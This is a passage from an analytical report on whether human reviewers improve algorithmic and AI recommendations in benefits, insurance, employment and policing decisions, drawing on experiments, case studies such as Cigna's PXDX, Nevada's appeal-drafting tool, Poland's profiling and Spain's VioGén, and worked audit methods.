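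The civil servants in the third study did not show selective adherence. Shortly before the study, the Dutch press had reported heavily on the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities relied on an algorithm that selected benefit applicants for scrutiny partly by nationality. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. That is plausible, but the study cannot separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between civil servants and the earlier participants, so it is unclear whether selective adherence is common among officials in ordinary times. Albright did find a similar pattern among Kentucky judges setting bail.

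Selective adherence can make review harmful even if the software treats everyone equally. For example, a system might recommend refusing 100 claims from each of two groups, with 10 of the refusals in each group being wrong. A reviewer corrects 8 of the wrong refusals in the group she sympathises with and 2 in the other. Her override rate of 5 percent looks unremarkable, and every override is correct. But the second group is left with four times as many wrong refusals as the first, and the review caused all of that difference.

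### Professionals with fair and discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied a similar problem with professionals and real money in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train AI models that graded the same people as job or loan applicants. "Generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly, while "fair" models used neither characteristic.

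Then 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair AI and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

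Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but relied little on either. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, close to chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. The paper concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

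The AI still changed who was chosen. Without it, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality gap remained, while the generic AI shifted choices against women and Italians. Even a weak influence on each choice can add up to a noticeable disadvantage for a group if the advice always disfavours it. An agency's reviewers could therefore disagree with the software constantly and still reproduce some of its bias.

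Gaudeul and colleagues also examined whether a fair AI might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. Someone who can judge applicants only roughly will sometimes mistakenly choose a person from a group she dislikes, and accurate grades could prevent those mistakes. The data did not support this, since participants' preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe participants as overriding the fair AI to suit their preferences, but it would be safer to say that the AI neither weakened nor strengthened the effect of their prejudices.

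Official summaries of the experiment give different impressions. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", whereas its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it was designed to be fair. A reader of only the later summary could easily conclude that the professionals had trusted the AI too much.

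Interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants are consistent with the point about blame. They saw their job as representing their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that they never found out whether their decisions or the AI's were right, and they wanted more guidance on when to override it.

People followed the AI they had been specifically warned about no less than the one without such a warning, which is a problem for the AI Act's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the duty falls on the company that builds the system, but the bias appears in the organisation that uses it. Psychological research finds causes in the individual and the organisation as well as in the design, and a software company can put a warning on the screen but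 does not set the adjuster's targets.

### Do fluent reasons make errors harder to catch?

A language model can supply reasons along with a recommendation. The draft letter in Dolan's case recommends refusal on the grounds that the damage to his back predates the accident. In principle this helps the adjuster, because she can check the stated reason against the records. It could also make her less likely to check, because a well-written explanation looks as if it was written by someone who has already read the file.

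There is little evidence from people doing comparable work. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper about access to food assistance in the United States, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots could help caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots' answers were accurate. That condition matters because a reviewer is there mainly for the cases in which the answer is wrong. Factual questions about programme rules are also easier to check than a judgment about the cause of an injury.

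*From Text to Trust* (2025) tested whether written analysis from a language model, GPT-4, helps people use a statistical model's recommendations. In an online experiment, participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. GPT-4's analysis discussed how each feature of the case might bear on the recommendation. It did not significantly improve people's decisions, whether they saw it all at once or one feature at a time. By itself, GPT-4 was right in only 59 percent of the income cases and 56 percent of the reoffending cases, less often than the statistical model, so its analysis offered limited insight. The participants were online workers paid $1.20 with a chance of a $1 bonus, and they may have read the analysis less carefully than a trained caseworker would.

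The danger of omissions is better supported. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes work with a large Canadian child welfare agency, in which language models could trace themes across a family's case but could not correctly identify which case notes contained information about the family's goals, especially in complex cases. A summary based on the notes the models selected would leave out relevant notes most often in those complex cases, where caseworkers most need help. The study did not test whether caseworkers would notice the omissions.

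How much people like a chatbot's advice is a poor predictor of whether they will follow it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed what they did with the money. Donations depend on personal values, so the result may not apply to claims, but it gives agencies a reason not to use staff satisfaction with a drafting tool to measure how much staff defer to it.

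So fluent text probably makes omissions harder to notice. It is less certain that fluency also makes people accept false statements they could have checked. A good test would give groups of claims staff the same wrong recommendation with a fluent reason, a clumsy reason or no reason, and count how many people in each group noticed the error. No published experiment appears to have done this.

### Rejecting good advice

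Reviewers can also trust a system too little. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, because they had seen it make mistakes. This happened even when they had seen the model do better than a human forecaster.

In an earlier study by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Kazim and Tomlinson describe, participants at first expected a computer aid to be reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation restored their trust and made them rely on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted. An agency that explains its software's weaknesses to make staff more careful could therefore make them more trusting instead.

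Reviewers are more likely to rely too much on a system when it has a good record, its errors are hard to see and checking for them takes a lot of work. They are more likely to reject its recommendations when its errors are obvious, a scandal has damaged its reputation or they believe they can judge something the computer cannot. The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed, for example, thought they were better at assessing an applicant's "soft" qualities and doubted that an AI could grade an interview.

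Trust therefore depends on the errors reviewers notice, which may not be the important ones. Suppose Dolan's adjuster often sees the software misspell drug names or confuse the left knee with the right. She may come to distrust all its summaries and waste time redoing good ones. If the software spells perfectly but regularly leaves out evidence of recovery, she will see no errors to learn from. If the vendor fixed only the visible mistakes, she would trust the summaries more even though they still left out the same evidence.

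The same reviewer may reject a correct recommendation to pay a claimant she finds unconvincing and accept a wrong recommendation to refuse when it confirms her suspicions. Training that only encourages staff to question the system more would reduce the second mistake and probably increase the first.

### The months after the experiment

Most of these experiments measure how people respond to a system they have just started using, while reviewers in an agency may use the same system every working day for years. Hoff and Bashir's model of trust, also described by Kazim and Tomlinson, distinguishes among a person's general tendency to trust automation, trust that depends on the situation, and trust learned through experience with a system. A short experiment can measure the general tendency quite well, but it leaves little time for learned trust to develop.

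That may explain why the Dutch studies and the older aviation research disagree. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that pilots and clinicians routinely use reliable automation, while many of their own participants had little experience of AI. Kazim and Tomlinson infer that automation bias could still appear among officials who have grown used to a system and not lived through a scandal. The inference is sensible, but testing it would mean following the same officials over time. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call for behavioural research on these biases in government and the organisational problems they can cause.

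Experience teaches reviewers how much to trust recommendations only if they learn whether their decisions were right. A participant in a laboratory study may be told the right answer after each practice case. But Dolan's adjuster will hear about a wrong refusal only if he appeals, perhaps a year later and possibly after she has moved to another job. Meanwhile, hundreds of other refusals will have passed without complaint, and she could easily take the lack of complaints as proof that the software was right.

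Reviewers' skills may also change. An adjuster who has built chronologies by hand for ten years knows where doctors tend to put notes about recovery that are easy to miss. A new colleague who has only read the software's chronologies has had no chance to learn this, and an hour-long experiment with experienced staff will not measure how the new colleague performs.

Experimenters also know which recommendations are wrong, because they planted the errors or recorded the outcomes beforehand. They usually include far more errors than a working system would produce, so that there are enough to measure. In a claims office, the right answer may still be in dispute even after an appeal. Laux and Ruschemeier note that this makes it hard to prove that automation bias occurred.

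## How many cases can a reviewer check properly?

Even a reviewer with no automation bias can read only so many files in a day. An agency can estimate that limit before buying any software, using the number of recommendations it expects, the number of reviewers it employs and the time a proper check takes.

### A day's work for eight reviewers

Suppose a benefits agency's software issues 1,000 recommendations a day and 100 of them are wrong. The agency has eight reviewers, each with 6.5 hours a day for reviewing, which gives them 3,120 minutes in total, or about 3.1 minutes a case. A careful reading takes 20 minutes, so together they can read 156 files carefully. Every figure here is an assumption, including the share of errors that reviewers catch under each of three policies:

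| Policy | Wrong recommendations among the cases reviewed | Share caught | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim all 1,000 cases | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Read 156 cases at random | About 16 | 80% | About 12 |
| Read 156 cases chosen as likely errors | 60 | 80% | 48 |

The first two policies differ too little to matter, since skimming would match random reading if it caught 12.5 percent of errors instead of 10. The third policy's lead is much safer, because skimming would have to catch nearly half of all errors to match it. The agency would need 52 reviewers to read every file carefully, and they would catch 80 errors.

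The law can give an agency a reason to choose skimming, the least effective policy. Under the British regulator's draft guidance, spot checks do not count as human involvement, so the second and third policies would leave 844 decisions a day solely automated. A reviewer who skims sees every case, although 3.1 minutes each may be too little for her involvement to be meaningful.

### Finding the likely errors

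The third policy works only if the agency can tell which recommendations are likely to be wrong. The system's own confidence is a poor guide when the system lacks the decisive fact. For instance, software that missed the note of Ray Dolan's earlier recovery could recommend refusing his operation with very high confidence. The agency therefore also needs other signals, such as a treating doctor's disagreement or conflicting records. A later section covers methods for routing cases.

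Two systems can be almost equally accurate and still need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent, probably because the second system's errors were easier to pick out in advance. On 1,000 recommendations a day, the difference would be 96 careful readings, or nearly five reviewers' work.

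Selection can also miss errors, so it makes sense to keep reading some unflagged cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI flags for payment errors in the main American food assistance programme and counted the jurisdictions that would reach a target. When the AI flagged every error it was assumed able to find, 21 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 27 if staff also carried out ordinary reviews. When the AI flagged only 60 percent of those errors, the counts fell to 17 and 25. In the invented agency, moving 30 of the 156 careful readings to random unflagged files would reduce the errors caught from 48 to about 40 a day, but the agency would learn what kinds of error its selection was missing.

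### Why people miss rare errors

The example assumes a careful reader catches 80 percent of errors however common they are. Research on visual search gives reason to doubt this. In a typical experiment, people look for a letter T among many Ls and say whether it is there. They miss it more often when it rarely appears, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which making the target rarer, with nothing else changed, raised the miss rate from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent.

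An analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications found that people became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, while their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. A claims reviewer affected in the same way would want stronger evidence before overriding a recommendation, so she would make fewer wrong overrides but also fewer correct ones. Expertise did not reliably reduce the effect, so experienced adjusters may be affected too.

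Mind wandering may explain much of why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each did 1,420 searches, with a target in either 10 or 50 percent of them. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare, though the researchers think rarity probably has some direct effect too.

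In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review remedies that failed, including a compulsory delay before answering and a display of the areas a person had not yet looked at. A minimum reading time for each claim might therefore achieve less than an agency hopes. In their own experiments, adding known targets helped people find more targets, but mainly ones that resembled those added.

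Reading a claim file is a different task from finding a letter T, and the published effect may be overstated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The effect was also stronger when people were told after every search whether they had been right, and claims reviewers seldom get such feedback. In some classification tasks without it, people did the opposite and began to count more things as targets. A reviewer who rarely sees an error and never learns how her cases ended might therefore start to object to sound recommendations.

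If the effect does carry over, it strengthens the case for selecting files. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in 10 percent of cases or fewer, and 10 percent is the error rate in the random sample. With a 40 percent miss rate, a reviewer reading random files would catch about 9 errors a day instead of 12. In the selected files, 38 percent of recommendations are wrong, so the reviewer has good reason to suspect each one.

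Better software would make each remaining error harder to catch. If the vendor cut errors from 100 to 20 a day, a reviewer reading 20 random files a day would come across about one every two and a half days instead of two a day. The public would still be better off, with 80 fewer wrong recommendations a day, but reviewers would add less. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues on these grounds that checking can become more expensive as accuracy improves.

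A second reviewer would not necessarily solve the problem either. If two people each miss 40 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only 16 percent. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see a similar stream of cases can develop the same bias. In the worst case, both would miss the same errors, and the second review would catch no additional ones.

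### Fatigue, quotas and backlogs

Attention also declines during a shift. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the research on monitoring, which finds that people detect signals less reliably as they become rarer and the watch goes on longer. Most of that research is about people watching for signals, but reading similar files all day probably poses much the same problem.

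Finding an error may sharpen attention only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had done one correct task in between. The numbers are small, so the speed of the decline is uncertain. Participants were often highly confident after missing a defect, so an agency cannot rely on asking its reviewers whether they are still paying attention.

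Under a quota, time spent on a difficult case leaves less for the others. Suppose an adjuster must finish 40 cases in 6.5 hours, just under 10 minutes each. If she spends an hour on the records in one case, she has about eight and a half minutes for each of the other 39. She can meet the quota by skimming those 39 or by not opening the records at all, and nobody will notice either choice that day.

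Backlog targets create the same pressure across a whole office. The American federal benchmark is for states to pay 93 percent of unemployment claims on time. Massachusetts paid only about half its claimants within 30 days in July 2025, according to Boston 25 News' *DUA Director, State Labor Secy. takes Boston 25 inside system*. Such targets exist for good reason, since people can lose their homes when payments are late. But because managers can count late payments every week while wrong refusals mostly stay hidden, an office under pressure will naturally put paying on time first.

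### Cigna's bulk denials

The shortest documented review times come from Cigna, a large American health insurer. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, which compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. If the two did not match, the system marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed the denial. Cigna's internal records showed that its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

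Cigna is a private company, and PXDX was a fixed list rather than AI. But many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so the doctor's signature served the same purpose as a reviewer's approval in a public agency. Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records and approved denials in batches. Every month, Cigna sent the doctors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their cases.

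Cigna's costs help explain why it used bulk signing. Former executives said that a conventional denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without review. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. At a few hundred dollars each, proper reviews would have cost more than the denials saved, but bulk signing made it profitable to refuse these claims.

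Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the figures. It also said PXDX reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. A congressional committee later asked the company for documents, and two members sued in California, alleging that Cigna had not carried out the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, according to The Hospitalist.

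Review without software could also be very brief. Jude Odu, who once worked in UnitedHealthcare's appeals and denials department, told the Florida broadcaster WUSF that nurses and a medical director would discuss a case for "maybe 30 seconds" before denying it. WLRN republished the interview as *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions*. This is one man's recollection, and the nurses may have read the file beforehand. Still, it is a reason not to assume that someone studied every claim before software was introduced. Cigna had previously paid for the nerve test without looking at the file.

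### Nevada's drafted appeal decisions

Nevada is a more favourable test of human review, because its reviewers already know the cases. When someone appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, an official called a referee holds a hearing and writes a decision. The state has worked with Google on a language model that reads the transcript and documents, compares them with the law and drafts the decision for the referee to approve.

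Officials' estimates of the time involved have varied widely. The figures below come from The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), and The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

| Date | Referee writes the decision | AI drafts it | Human check of the draft |
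|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 3 hours on average | 5 minutes | No figure |
| May 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |

The referee was at the hearing and may remember what the witnesses said, which makes a check of three to five minutes more reasonable. But a hearing can last five hours. At 150 words a minute, the transcript would run to 45,000 words and take about three hours to read. To spot an omission in a few minutes, the referee would have to rely on memory and notes, which is harder if she has held several other hearings since.

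Based on the 2026 figures, the referee would spend at least two and a half hours less on a complex decision that once took three hours, but would save no time on a simple one that took 10 minutes. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the state would save time only if review was "very cursory" (*Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*). That seems right for simple appeals but too pessimistic for long ones.

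Nevada officials spoke in 2025 as though the AI tool was already in use. The state's employment department claimed in an award entry, Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), that it had cut turnaround times by up to 75 percent, but gave no error rate. CDO Magazine's *Nevada Uses AI to Slash Unemployment Claims Backlog* (2025) reported 99.99 percent accuracy. But disappointing accuracy had delayed the tool, and in March 2026 the department was still planning to introduce it "in the coming weeks". In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong law or failed to use all the documents. The department's director said developers had fixed both problems.

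The contract with Google requires the tool's decisions to be at least 90 percent correct, as judged by state workers, although the department wants a somewhat higher rate. A tool that only just met this requirement would get one draft in ten wrong, the same rate as in the invented agency.

Nevada's backlog fell before the tool launched, so the tool does not explain the drop. In September 2024, when the launch was still months away, the director told Gizmodo that pending appeals had dropped from more than 40,000 to fewer than 5,000. The department therefore had time for long checks when the tool arrived. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion article in The Nevada Independent, describes the tool as in use, but Nevada does not appear to have published error rates or review times from live cases.

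### Where the saved time goes

An agency that saves time on drafting can use that time to check decisions or to process more cases. Suppose a Nevada referee has 6.5 hours a day for decisions, apart from hearings. If each decision takes three hours to write, she can complete two a day. If she checks AI drafts instead, she can approve 13 a day at 30 minutes each, or 78 at five minutes each. If one draft in ten is wrong, she would face about one wrong draft a day at the slower pace and eight at the faster one. The agency could ask her for four decisions a day, which would double her output and give her more than an hour and a half to check each draft.

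Managers have strong reasons to choose volume, since more decisions reduce the backlog and justify the cost of the software. *Wrong answers, faster* argues that a reviewer who often rejects drafts will become known as the bottleneck. If the department sets her target by assuming she will approve most drafts quickly, she will miss it whenever she finds several that need rewriting.

Published figures on time saved rarely show how staff used it. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, a British minister told Parliament in 2025 that automation at the Department for Work and Pensions had handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours. That is about 4.6 minutes a claim. If the invented agency saved as much time per case and spent all of it on checking, its reviewers would have 7.7 minutes a case, well short of the 20 minutes a careful reading takes.

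AI may also increase the number of cases. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate. It would approve one and a half times as many harmful applications as before. Benefits agencies could face a similar increase in cases if AI makes it easier for people to write claims and appeals. That would help people who now give up, but each of their cases would need a reviewer's time.

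Some of the time saved on drafting used to go to checking the evidence. A referee who writes a decision from scratch has to find the evidence for each finding, and may discover that a witness contradicted himself or that a document is missing. When she starts from a finished draft, she has to go looking for those problems, so she may need longer to check it than she used to spend rereading her own work.

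## How can an agency tell whether review improves decisions?

EDPS calls oversight effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". An agency cannot establish this from its override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers depart from the recommendation, because the rate does not show whether the reviewer or the software was right. The override rate is often the only figure an agency has about its reviewers, since claims software can record every override.

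### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two benefits offices, Ashby and Milton, each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers in each office override 60, a rate of 6 percent. At Ashby, 40 of the overrides are correct and 20 are wrong. At Milton, 25 are correct and 35 are wrong. The number of errors left follows from a simple rule:

errors after review = errors before review − correct overrides + wrong overrides

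Ashby ends up with 100 − 40 + 20 = 80 errors, and Milton with 100 − 25 + 35 = 110, which is 10 more than if every recommendation had been accepted without review.

On yes-or-no decisions, review reduces errors whenever more than half of the overrides are correct. An agency cannot tell from the override rate alone whether this is the case. If the AI's recommendations include 100 errors, 60 overrides could leave as few as 40 errors or as many as 160. The number of overrides does limit the benefit, because each override can correct at most one error.

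Sums of money need a different measure, because an override can be partly correct. An agency can compare the average error before and after review. For example, if Ray Dolan's adjuster raises the reserve for his back claim from $12,000 to $18,000 when $30,000 is right, she cuts the error from $18,000 to $12,000.

Reviewers' time also matters. The eight reviewers in the earlier example spend 52 hours on 1,000 recommendations. If they did as well as Ashby's reviewers, they would spend 2.6 hours for each error they removed.

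### Which mistakes cost more

An agency that counts a wrongful payment and a wrongful denial as one error each in effect treats them as equally bad. A wrongful payment costs the agency money, some of which it may recover, but a wrongful denial can cause a claimant to lose her home or leave her in pain and off work for months.

Suppose Ashby's reviewers are strict and Milton's are lenient. Ashby's 40 correct overrides all stop payments to people who do not qualify, and its 20 wrong ones all refuse people who do. Milton's 25 correct overrides all approve valid claims that the AI recommended refusing, and its 35 wrong ones all pay invalid claims. The table gives the cost in units of one wrongful payment.

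| | Ashby | Milton |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wrongful payments | −40 | +35 |
| Change in wrongful denials | +20 | −25 |
| Change in total cost if a denial costs the same as a payment | −20 | +10 |
| Change in total cost if a denial costs three times as much | +20 | −40 |

When wrongful denials are given the higher weight, Ashby's review does harm and Milton's does good. Ashby's becomes harmful once a wrongful denial is considered more than twice as bad as a wrongful payment, and Milton's becomes useful once it is considered more than 1.4 times as bad. Officials therefore only need to decide whether their weight falls above or below each threshold. They should decide this before they see the results, or they will be tempted to pick a weight that makes their reviewers look good.

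### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The software scored 24 items, eight from existing records and the rest from an interview, and a counsellor could change the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles. Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed at least one, so many knew how to override the software but rarely did.

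At that rate, counsellors can have corrected at most 58 profiles in 10,000. If 5 percent of the profiles were wrong, counsellors left at least 442 of every 500 mistakes uncorrected. A thorough review would lead to so few changes only if the software was almost never wrong. That is hard to believe, because its questionnaire offered 22 answers to a question about obstacles to work, and none covered homelessness or a criminal record.

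The working conditions also suggest that counsellors left errors uncorrected rather than finding none. The average interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change. Staff feared repercussions if someone later questioned a decision, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, and EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

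However, the override rate understates the counsellors' influence. They asked open questions and then chose the closest answer from a list that the unemployed person could not see. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whom employers would not hire without an address. A choice like that could change someone's profile without being logged as an override. The ministry could have measured this influence by having two counsellors code the same interview and comparing the resulting profiles.

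Poland's audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and 44 percent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, rather than the government, should have decided what data the system used. The government then moved to abolish the scoring by December 2019.

### Spain's domestic violence scores

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported a violent partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer enters the woman's answers to a series of questions, and the resulting score determines how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Officials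 still gave a figure of about 95 percent in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), so the later figure may rest on old data.

*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, concludes from the 95 percent of scores left unchanged that officers "are delegating their agency onto the system". They may be, but careful officers would also leave 95 percent unchanged if that share of the scores were right. The audit also says at one point that 95 percent of *officers* left the score unchanged, which is a different claim. In Poland, for example, half of the counsellors had changed at least one profile, although the override rate was below 1 percent.

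According to The New York Times, about 14 percent of the women VioGén scored at low risk, and 8 percent of those it scored at negligible risk, reported being harmed again. A judicial review examined the cases of 98 murdered women, and the newspaper found that 55 of them had one of those two scores.

That last figure is weaker evidence against the tool than it looks. Suppose 80 percent of all the women assessed had low or negligible scores. With 56 percent of these deaths in that group, women with higher scores would have been about three times as likely to be killed. The tool would then have ranked the risks fairly well, even though it gave most of the victims low or negligible scores. Police also give more protection to women with high scores, which may have prevented some deaths in that group. Judging the officers as well as the software would require comparing the scores they raised with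 the scores they left unchanged.

In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme after questions about its effectiveness (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

### Auditing overrides and accepted recommendations

The quickest useful check is to audit the overrides. Under the rule above, the net effect of review on yes-or-no decisions depends only on how many overrides were correct and how many were wrong. A senior adjuster who spends 20 minutes on each file can check all 60 of Ashby's overrides in 20 hours and learn that review removed 20 errors.

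She will not learn that Ashby's reviewers accepted another 60 wrong recommendations. To estimate that number, she needs to check a random sample of the 940 recommendations they accepted. In a sample of 200, which takes 67 hours to read, she can expect to find about 13 errors. That suggests about 61 errors in all 940, give or take roughly 32. To halve that margin, she would have to read four times as many files.

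The sample should include decisions in the claimant's favour. If auditors examine only refusals, they will find no wrongful payments, and a reviewer who knows this can avoid criticism by approving anything doubtful. Before the audit starts, the agency should decide whether it will try to recover any overpayments found, because staff may be reluctant to report one that would leave a claimant in debt.

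An auditor can judge only what is in the file. If the note of Dolan's recovery never reached the pool, the refusal of his operation will look sound to her too. In decisions about risk, she may have no way to learn the right answer. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether he would have committed a crime if released.

### Seeded cases

Audits are slow because most accepted recommendations are right. An agency can test reviewers faster by planting errors. It places a seeded case, a file with a recommendation it knows to be wrong, in a reviewer's ordinary queue and checks whether she notices the error.

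The number of cases needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a margin of *d* at 95 percent confidence, the usual formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the share of errors that reviewers catch. The agency does not know *p* in advance, so it can assume 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* comes to about 96. If reviewers caught 58 of 96 seeded errors, the agency could say that they catch roughly 50 to 70 percent of errors of that kind. A margin of 5 points would take about 384 cases.

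A sample of 96 cases is large enough to assess an office as a whole, but not individual reviewers. Split among eight reviewers, it gives 12 cases each, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points per reviewer. If a manager ranked staff on those results, the ranking would mostly reflect chance.

Reviewers need at most 32 hours to read the 96 files, but someone has to build them with realistic medical records and letters. The agency must also intercept each case before anyone receives a false refusal or payment. The bigger weakness is that staff can plant only the errors they have thought of. If they plant wrong dates and mismatched names, reviewers may score well and still miss a chronology that leaves out a recovery. Real mistakes found on appeal or in an audit make better material than invented ones.

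Seeding can also change the performance it measures, because people tend to be more alert when errors are more common. Becker and colleagues found that known targets mainly helped people find similar ones, so a long-running programme could improve scores on seeded errors but do little to help people catch other errors.

Seeded errors also don't measure how often reviewers override correct recommendations, which can easily cancel out the benefit of review. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 wrong recommendations but also override 5 percent of the 900 right ones. They add 45 errors, so the net gain is only 15. At 7 percent they would add 63 errors, more than they removed. An agency could seed sound recommendations to measure this, but it would need about 456 of them to estimate a 5 percent rate to within two points, which is more work than auditing real overrides.

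### A second opinion without the recommendation

In a blind second review, another person decides a sample of cases from the original records, without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. Comparing the two sets of decisions shows how much the recommendation may be influencing the first reviewers. If blind reviewers depart from the recommendation in 14 percent of cases and ordinary reviewers in only 6 percent, the ordinary reviewers may be deferring to the software. When the decision is an amount, ordinary reviewers may be anchoring on the software's figure if their own figures are consistently closer to it than the blind reviewers' are.

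When the two reviewers disagree, a panel or a specialist has to decide who is right. Suppose they disagree on 30 files out of 200, and the panel sides with the blind reviewer on 18 and with the ordinary reviewer on 12. Chance could easily produce such a split, so it is only weak evidence that the recommendation leads staff to wrong decisions.

Blind review takes more staff time than an audit because the second person does the whole job again. In a complex Nevada unemployment appeal, that could mean three hours of writing in addition to reviewing the hearing record. Blind review also misses errors that both people make. Two adjusters with the same training may misread a rule in the same way, and two who rely on the software's chronology will both miss the recovery note.

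### Random assignment

Before-and-after figures, like Milliman's for the Illinois risk pool, cannot isolate the effect of a score, but random assignment can. If an agency randomly chooses which cases get a recommendation, or which offices get a tool, any other differences between the two groups should be due to chance.

To learn whether reviewers improve the software's decisions, an agency needs to let some recommendations take effect without review. This would be hard to defend for refusals and might be unlawful, but it is easier to defend for approvals. The New Zealand accident insurer already lets its system approve claims alone, so it could send a random share of those claims to staff and compare the results. For refusals, an agency can record what the software recommended and have auditors judge both the recommendation and the final decision. An agency can also learn whether the software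 improves the reviewers' decisions by hiding the recommendation from them in a random half of cases.

A trial needs about 3,200 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in errors from 10 percent to 8 percent, and someone has to establish the right answer in all 6,400. At 20 minutes a file, that takes more than 2,100 hours. A reviewer who sees recommendations in half of her cases may also start to apply the software's patterns to the other half. Assigning whole offices to one group or the other avoids this problem but leaves few units to compare. A three-month trial will also miss any slow loss of reviewers' skill.

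Some agencies can use the randomness in how they already assign cases. If each new file goes to the next free reviewer, reviewers who often override the AI and those who rarely do will receive similar cases, so the agency can compare how their decisions turn out. The comparison fails if managers send difficult claims to experienced staff, as happened in the Illinois pool. Researchers have used both approaches to study caseworkers and judges.

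### What appeals leave out

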